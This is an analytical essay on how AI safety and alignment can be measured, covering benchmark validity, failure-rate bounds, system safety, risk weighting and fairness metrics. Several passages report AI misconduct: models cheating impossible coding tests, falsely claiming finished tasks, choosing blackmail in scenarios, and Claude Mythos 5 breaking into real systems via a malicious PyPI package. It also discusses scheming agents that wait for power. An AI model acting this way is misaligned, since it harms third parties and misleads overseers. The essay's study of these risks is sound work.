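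Optimisation makes these gaps more serious. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, since the system has to prove its code correct for all cases, not just the tested ones. But the proof only shows that the code meets its specification. A system rewarded for passing the checker could still write code that returns the empty list every time, with a valid proof, if the specification allows it. Ammann's plan acknowledges that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit both carefully.

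A formal definition removes doubt about whether a metric tracks the defined property, but people can still doubt whether that property is the one they wanted. In differential privacy, they can question the choice of neighbouring datasets and how much privacy loss to accept. In guaranteed safe AI, they can question the specification. A definition also cannot make a world model accurate or a sample large enough. Its advantage is that people can inspect it and argue about it before anyone relies on the number. Someone who notices that an empty list satisfies a specification can point to the missing condition, whereas someone who distrusts a count of refusal phrases has to read the replies.

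## The view that alignment can only be inferred from signs

Before releasing an AI system, developers want to know whether it will act against their intent once people are using it, which is roughly what safety researchers mean by alignment. A precise definition of alignment is not much use at that stage if nobody can safely observe the behavior it describes. Some researchers argue that nobody can measure alignment directly in a very capable system. On this view, every test of alignment is an indicator metric, and someone has to judge how much the result implies about whether the system is aligned.

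### Why researchers study substitutes

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out the argument in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, with each generation helping people study the next. The result is an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A useful assessment has to be calibrated and show a low risk.

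The direct way to find out whether an agent would do serious harm is to give it real opportunities and watch, but this is unsafe because a misaligned agent might take them. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with planted flaws, and probes that read a model's internal states. Suppose they train a small model to slip bugs into code, and a probe detects the bad intent 95% of the time. That result comes from one small model with one planted flaw. Researchers must still judge whether the probe would work on a larger model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it, and they can't settle this by running more tests on the small model.

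Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Scientists in other fields make bad judgements too, but later work usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only when harm occurs.

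The premise concerns sufficiently advanced systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when a coding task is impossible, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Those rates define how often the models cheat or lie on those tasks, but they only signal how a model would behave with control of a company's servers. The argument therefore shows that developers can't safely observe misaligned behaviour where failure would do great harm, not that such behaviour is unobservable in principle.

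### Whether capabilities research is different

Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Its targets are generally easy to measure, so developers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat.

Someone could object that capability scores are signs too. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that every benchmark rests on theoretical assumptions about the ability it is supposed to measure, and that a benchmark fails if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass it. It also argues that researchers gradually redefine an ability to match what their benchmarks can measure. This seems right about broad abilities. A score on reasoning puzzles is a sign of reasoning, just as a medical exam score is a sign of being a good doctor.

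Capability and alignment metrics still differ, but the difference is in how much harm it can take to discover that a metric is misleading. If a coding benchmark is misleading, customers soon notice that the software doesn't work, and the developer can try again. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader similarly argues that capabilities research has revenue as an outside check and can recover from failure, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement.

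Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capabilities research, because companies will then spend heavily on solving them. He also thinks that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is a good argument that the experiments themselves can be evaluated, since other researchers can check whether a probe finds a planted flaw. It is a weaker argument that the results carry over to a far more capable model, and Carlsmith allows that solutions from other fields may come too late.

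### Ten papers can be worth little more than one

Bowkis and colleagues' other main concern is combining results that are individually correct. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them fails.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A researcher initially puts the probability of scheming at 50%. She then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are now 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.002%. But suppose she still sees a 10% chance that the theory all ten papers share is wrong, which would make their results uninformative and leave the probability at 50%. Her estimate should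 then be about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher. An eleventh paper that assumed the theory would hardly change her estimate, but a good test of the theory would.

Nobody has a list of the shared assumptions. Papers may share a method, reviewers may share a bias, and AI agents that do research may share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make errors harder to find for other reasons too. Training agents on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as revealing to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". An agent could pick out a few key papers to simplify the sum, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's choice.

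### When a score is a valid sign

In *The Concept of Validity*, the psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results. A thermometer meets this condition because warmer air makes the liquid expand. The condition treats the arrow from hidden attribute to score in a reflective model as a literal causal claim. They conclude that people who validate tests should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

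On this account, a count of refusal phrases isn't a valid measure of withheld help if training produces both and neither causes the other, even if they always occur together. The count could still be a useful indicator, because prediction only requires the correlation to last, but a causal link gives people a reason to expect it to last. To call an honesty test valid, a developer has to show that differences in honesty, rather than differences in knowledge or in recognising tests, cause the differences in scores.

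A valid test for comparing AI systems may not show how training changes any one of them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that measurement models for differences between people don't describe what happens within one person. Borsboom (2015) also defends this position in *What is causal about individual differences?*, arguing that differences in a trait may cause differences in scores across people even if the trait has no causal role inside any one of them. Similarly, a test could rank fifty AI systems correctly by honesty without showing that training one of them to score higher makes it more honest. To conclude that, researchers would need a model of how that system produces its answers.

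Validity can also fail when a test moves to a new population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving human psychological tests to language models with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. A reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. The condition they want researchers to check is measurement invariance:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

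Here *X* is the test score, *ξ* is the trait, *g* is a group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. Members of a group with trait level *y* must have the same distribution of scores as everyone else with that level. This can fail on a personality questionnaire. Many questions are reversed, so on a scale from 1 to 5 the scorer counts a 4 as a 2. If half the questions are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3. Average human scores in one reference sample run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like a normal person's even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

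### Safety scores that follow general capability

Correlations can reveal that a score doesn't measure what it is named for, though they can't establish a causal link. Psychologists look for convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that those tests agree less with tests of other traits.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks differed from tests of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into the single weighted score that varied most across the models. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means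 one reverses the other. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
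| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on ETHICS correlated about as strongly with general capability. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a developer could train a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

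The choice of formula alone can produce this effect. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and always states 60% confidence, while another is right on 90% and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

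A high correlation with capability doesn't always count against a benchmark, because some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. TruthfulQA measures how often a model answers its 817 questions correctly, so better-informed models should do well. But it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of honesty, which is about whether a model says what it believes. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either.

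### What later tests found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were unreliable or barely differed between models, and grouped the rest by what they were supposed to measure. Tests of the same capability ranked models similarly, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many correlations between tests were close to zero or negative. These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

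Desai and colleagues also found that the way benchmarks are scored can affect the correlation between them more than their subject does. They estimated that a shared format contributed about twice as much to the correlation between two benchmarks as a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used a judge model, a shared concept had no detectable positive effect.

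One of their examples is BBQ, a bias benchmark with questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", to which the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so a low score may not reflect bias. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

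These weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that a concept like bias may cover several different things, and a good test of one needn't agree with a good test of another. But anyone who uses such a test as a sign of "safety" has to say which of these things it indicates. The researchers also found that models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too, a separate failing that tests of over-refusal detected as intended.

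The same problem affects tests of AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024–25. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

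Two scores from the same benchmark can differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with capability. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of +0.16.

Another of the three, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of the 18 models. It also had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science, so its safety result may be partly due to incompetence.

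Small samples make these patterns easy to misread. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, but the correlation went from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18. They also found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40, and it is unclear from the data whether the two really differ. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and likewise judged that researchers still know too little about how capability scores relate to robust safety. One obstacle is that organisations use different attacks, numbers of attempts and judges.

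### Defining alignment as a failure rate

A behaviourist, who defines traits by behaviour rather than hidden states, can reply that alignment should be defined by the share of a system's acts in deployment that go against its developers' intent. This metric would be constitutive of alignment, so evaluators wouldn't need to find a hidden attribute or show that it causes a score.

Nobody can count the acts before they happen, so developers can only estimate the rate from tests. Even a perfect test result leaves that rate uncertain. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, developers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would produce nearly 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

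| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The limit is a worst case, and the true rate could be zero, but even a more moderate estimate implies many failures. Someone who at first considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 after the same tests, which would mean about 100,000 failures in a billion uses. To limit the expected number of failures to one, developers would need to run about as many tests as there will be uses.

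These calculations also assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 scenarios, and a model always treats the rewordings alike, they count as 100 tests and the limit rises to 3%. If the tests leave out a kind of use that makes up 1% of real use, they put no limit on failures there, and total failures could exceed 10 million in a billion uses. The assumption also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even when the developer copies the test prompts from real users.

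The behaviourist's definition works well for failures that are frequent, visible and repairable. A company can release a customer-service chatbot to 1% of its customers, count how often it promises refunds against company policy, and fix the problem before releasing it to the rest. This measures the failure directly, so the claim that alignment can only be inferred from signs is too strong for such cases. The claim is much more plausible for acts that nobody can undo, or that a scheming system hides or postpones until it has more power. If the system is scheming, a low count in the first month may mean only that it is waiting.

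The definition also needs a rule for which acts count as failures. If a customer asks the chatbot to delete an account and the chatbot first asks why, it may be following the company's wishes and ignoring the customer's. Two evaluators with the same complete log could report different failure rates because they disagree about whose intent matters.

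## The view that safety is fixed by human norms and the setting of use

Some safety engineers and technology researchers think the meaning of "safe" is a question about people, which a log of a system's outputs can't answer. They call a system safe when it does no more harm to people in a particular setting than those people should have to accept. That depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, which other protections are in place and what counts as harm. A score computed on a model alone leaves all of this out, so on this view it can't define safety, however accurate it is.

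On this view, an evaluator could know everything about a model and still not know whether it was safe. People who infer alignment from signs have a different worry, that they can't see enough of the model.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

The main argument comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident, such as a ferry leaving port with its doors open. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, as a pioneer of the field. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson separates safety from reliability, which is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench but not its safety, which depends on the plant where it is installed. Leveson also gives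 the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall. Firing it in the desert may harm nobody, but firing it in the mall probably will harm someone.

Accidents can also happen when every part meets its specification. Leveson describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, as expected. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The designers had overlooked how the legs and software would interact, and testing each against its own requirements would not have revealed the problem.

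Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the argument to AI. They argue that responsible designers need a model's scores on benchmarks for fairness, alignment or robustness, but that these scores are properties of one component and don't establish safety on their own. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the airliner. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, pilots didn't know about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

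For AI models, the most common version of the argument is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that phishing emails are ordinary emails. A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never processes. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

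An attacker can also divide a harmful request into harmless ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to modify a virus so that the immune system won't detect it. A model would refuse that request, but it would probably answer a series of mundane questions that students and vaccine researchers also ask, on subjects such as viral surface proteins. A model could therefore score perfectly on a test of single harmful requests and still help this attacker.

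### Behaviour that is dangerous almost anywhere

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has consented. For the remaining exceptions, producing the material is all or most of the harm, so the rate at which a model produces it comes close to defining that harm.

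Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either don't help. This is good advice about where to intervene, but it doesn't settle what safety is, just as making a plant safer by replacing a valve doesn't show that safety is a property of valves.

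A better objection is that the phishing argument relies on the model seeing only a fragment of the attack, whereas an AI agent that carries out a whole task sees much more. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

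Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident and added further signs of reality. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such recklessness is dangerous in almost any setting where an agent can reach other people's computers.

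The setting still mattered. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also says Claude should behave well when other protections fail. These claims are compatible because the harm required both a reckless model and an open internet connection.

Leveson therefore seems right that no score on a component can be the whole of safety, but she goes too far when she calls statements about the safety of a valve meaningless without its context. An engineer can say that a valve is safe in any plant that runs below a certain pressure. Similarly, a claim that a model won't attack outside systems in any setting of a stated kind would be very useful to a developer, but only if the developer knew that the setting was of that kind.

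### Risk as severity times likelihood

Engineers often account for the setting of use by calculating risk. *Risk and uncertainty* (Oxford University Press) defines the risk of an unwanted event as its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause. By this definition, a 1% chance of losing $1 million is the same risk as a 10% chance of losing $100,000.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only for predefined, known risks, such as toxic replies or a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which give every failure the same weight. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues categorized the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

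They also found that only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. This matters if human norms determine what "safe" means. When a benchmark's designers don't say whose norms they used, they have probably used their own, and a developer who reports the score has adopted those norms without examining them.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Measuring What Matters*, which collected a wider set of 791 measures related to principles such as fairness, privacy and trust. More than half assessed the model itself, and about a quarter assessed how people interact with its output. They distinguish a measure from a criterion, which is the limit that separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones, and from the hazard and harm that may follow when a value crosses that limit. For a hospital chatbot,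 the measure might be the share of dosage questions it gets wrong, the criterion one in a thousand, the hazard a wrong dose on a nurse's screen, and the harm a poisoned patient. They found that many measures came without guidance on setting the limit, or had no clear connection to where people experience the harm.

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for likelihood. They take the share of harmful requests in a category that a model doesn't refuse and multiply it by how often people make such requests in real use:

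estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their summary table swaps the refusal rates and the results for the last two categories, so the figures below come from their appendix, which agrees with the formula.

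| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million of all requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model's rate of failing to refuse is about 9 times as high for sexual content as for self-harm. People also ask for sexual content about 120 times as often, so the model lets through about 1,000 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests.

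On its own, the refusal rate is at best an indicator of how much harmful material a model gives people. The formula defines exposure as the product of two numbers, one of which is the failure rate, so the metric partly defines exposure. This works only if the benchmark's requests resemble the ones that real users make in each category, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. Any mistakes in deciding what counts as a refusal also carry over into the metric.

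Severity matters as well as frequency, so the few requests about self-harm that the model fails to refuse may matter more than thousands about sexual content. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized company that runs a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. The company handles about 3.6 million requests a year, and about 1% of them, or 36,000, are attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The benchmark failure rate of 0.6% gives 216 violations. If 0.2% of those lead to legal action, the company can expect 0.43 cases a year, which would cost it roughly $14,000 a year at an average of about $31,600 a case. Yu and colleagues present this only as a rough estimate. It treats every attempt to get around the safeguards as an attempt to obtain copyrighted text, so it must overstate the number of violations.

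The severity of some harms can be measured in money, but for most harms somebody has to choose a unit. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels of urgency from a clinical scale and used experts' judgements to convert them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The choice of weights can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose that in every thousand conversations, model A fails ten at the third level and one at the fourth, while model B fails two at the third level and three at the fourth. With these weights A scores 5.0 and B scores 3.8, so A looks more dangerous. If the experts had given the third level a weight of 0.1, the scores would be 2.0 and 3.2, and B would look more dangerous, even though both models behaved the same way as before.

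Total harm also depends on how many people use a system. The trial found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of this use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health ministry deciding which company to talk to first needs this estimate. It would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots, who needs the risk per conversation. For the same reason, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the proper way to compare organisations' safety is to calculate accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

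Even a correct risk figure doesn't determine whether people should accept the risk. Dulac and colleagues regard this as partly a moral and political question, which engineers can inform but can't answer definitively. Followers of the precautionary principle take precautions against a sufficiently bad outcome without first working out its probability, so they may reject a system that people who weigh risks against benefits accept, even if both groups agree on every measurement.

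### Counting incidents

A count of actual incidents seems to avoid these problems because it records what happened to people in a real setting. If someone defines realised harm as the number of incidents of a stated kind over a stated period, the true count equals realised harm by definition.

The reported count is an estimate of the true one, because investigators can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents. That search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

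Turning the count into a rate is harder. The first three incidents involved six test runs, about one in 23,500 of the 141,000 transcripts. All four involved seven runs, about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the larger search. These rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. The smaller set is the better denominator for the risk of a break-in during a cybersecurity test, because most transcripts in the larger set showed no sign of internet access. The lower rate is also accurate, though, and someone could quote it to make the incidents look rare.

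Incident counts are indicator metrics for future harm, because the system may change after the incidents are counted. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, though the risk was never zero. Leveson notes that engineers had data from earlier launches showing erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Such warnings can reveal a hazard before anyone dies, but they help only if the people who decide whether to launch receive and act on them.

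AI systems change faster than space shuttles did. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and added monitors that can block an attack in progress. If next year's count is zero, the reason may be better models, better isolation, better monitors or luck. An incident count measures the whole system's performance, as Leveson would want, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

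### Thresholds written into rules

An institution can make a metric define safety by deciding that it does. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes a common method for designing structures in which a formula relating loads and strengths determines the "safe set" of designs. A building code might, for example, require engineers to multiply the expected load on a beam by 1.5 and divide the beam's strength by 1.25. A beam with a strength of 100 and an expected load of 50 passes, because its adjusted strength of 80 is greater than the adjusted load of 75. Under that code, "safe" means passing this calculation.

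Many rules rely on a threshold or definition that people have chosen. Econlib, an online economics library, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a safety threshold of one additional death in a million when it limits what factories may discharge. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that policymakers seemed to have converged, "rather arbitrarily", on 10²⁶ operations of training computation as the level above which a model's risks justify intervention. A legislature could also choose one of several competing definitions of fairness.

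Such a decision can settle who complies. If the law requires developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ must report and one that used 5 × 10²⁵ doesn't have to. Nobody has to investigate how dangerous either model is. A rule can be useful even if its threshold is arbitrary, because developers know the threshold in advance and inspectors can apply it to everyone in the same way.

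A decision about what counts as safe doesn't determine who is harmed. A smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one, and a beam that passes the calculation can still collapse under a heavier load than anyone expected. In a comment on the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a reader imagines two cars with identical metal rods, one built where a safety standard for the rods exists and one where none exists. The cars are equally safe because the standard doesn't make the rods stronger. The reader still thinks it would be foolish to use a rod without the standard, which gives the builder a reason to trust the rod.

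Rules affect harm by changing what people do. A good building code leads builders to use stronger beams, while a bad one may lead them to spend money on whatever the formula rewards. Dahler-Larsen (2014), in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, studies this influence in public management. Critics often say that performance indicators have "unintended consequences", but Dahler-Larsen objects that this phrase relies on doubtful assumptions about what people intended and whether the indicators are valid. He proposes the term "constitutive effects", which draws attention to the political side of indicators.

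Suppose a regulator publishes a table ranking AI developers by refusal rate. Developers hire teams to raise their rates, journalists use the table to decide which companies act responsibly, and engineers who work on other hazards find it harder to get funding. Even if nobody cheats or misreads the table, the indicator has changed what people treat as safety work and given some of them more power than others.

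Dahler-Larsen uses "constitutive" to describe what an indicator does to an institution, whereas a constitutive metric here is part of the definition of a property. A metric can be constitutive in either sense without the other. The refusal rates in the league table could reorganise an industry and still only signal how much harm its models do. The privacy parameter *ε* defines how much an algorithm's output can reveal about one person's record, whether or not it affects any institution.

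A metric that only signals safety can come to define it. If a league table of refusal rates shapes an industry for long enough, people may start using "safe" to mean a high refusal rate. Wittgenstein described this kind of shift from symptom to definition.

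## Whether a formal definition supplies a usable measure: fairness, unlearning, deception and shutdown

Measuring a safety property by its definition requires both the definition and a way to compute or bound the value it refers to. Differential privacy has both, since developers can prove a bound on *ε*. Researchers have also written formal definitions of fairness, removing data from a trained model, lying, and complying with a request to shut down. For these properties, either finding the value has been harder than writing the definition, or there are too many definitions to choose from.

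### Fairness

Some American courts use programs that score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that one of them, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants, because among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims about the numbers could be true, and that the disparity ProPublica reported largely follows from the equal reliability Northpointe claimed.

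ProPublica and Northpointe used different definitions of fairness. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, meaning that each group has the same false-positive rate (the share of people who don't reoffend whom the program labels high-risk) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders whom it labels low-risk). Northpointe wanted predictive parity, meaning that each group has the same precision (the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right). A third definition, demographic parity, requires only that the program label the same share of each group high-risk.

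Each fairness definition compares shares that anyone with complete records of labels and outcomes could count, so the metrics define the property rather than only signal it. But one program usually can't satisfy all the definitions, for example when it scores two groups and more people reoffend in one than in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
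| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Others labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| Miss rate | 100/500 = 0.2 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Share labelled high-risk | 50% | 20% |

The program has the same precision and the same miss rate in both groups, but someone in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. Chouldechova gives the general identity:

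FPR = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, *p* is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), PPV is the precision and FNR is the miss rate. Correct high-risk labels make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk labels for each correct one, and dividing the wrong labels by the 1 − *p* who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate. This rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Any other algorithm with the same precision and miss rate would produce the same gap between these groups.

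The designer can equalise the error rates by giving up equal precision. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 0.20 would produce 160 wrong high-risk labels alongside the 160 right ones, so a high-risk label would be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. Demographic parity would produce more wrong labels in group B. The program would have to label 500 people there high-risk, and at least 300 of those labels would be wrong because only 200 people reoffend. A program with no false positives could have equal precision and equal error rates, but even a perfect program would violate demographic parity here.

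COMPAS fits this pattern. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, those base rates alone would make its false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, and at a given base rate and precision, a lower miss rate means a higher false-positive rate.

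People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about which definition matters, partly because that depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose people with low scores get 6 months and people with high scores get 18. Among people who won't reoffend, group A's average sentence is then 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months longer than group B's. Someone who objects to that has a reason to want equal false-positive rates. If a high score led to help with housing or addiction instead of a longer sentence, a reoffender with a low score would have more reason to complain. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime, though it may suit hiring or university admissions.

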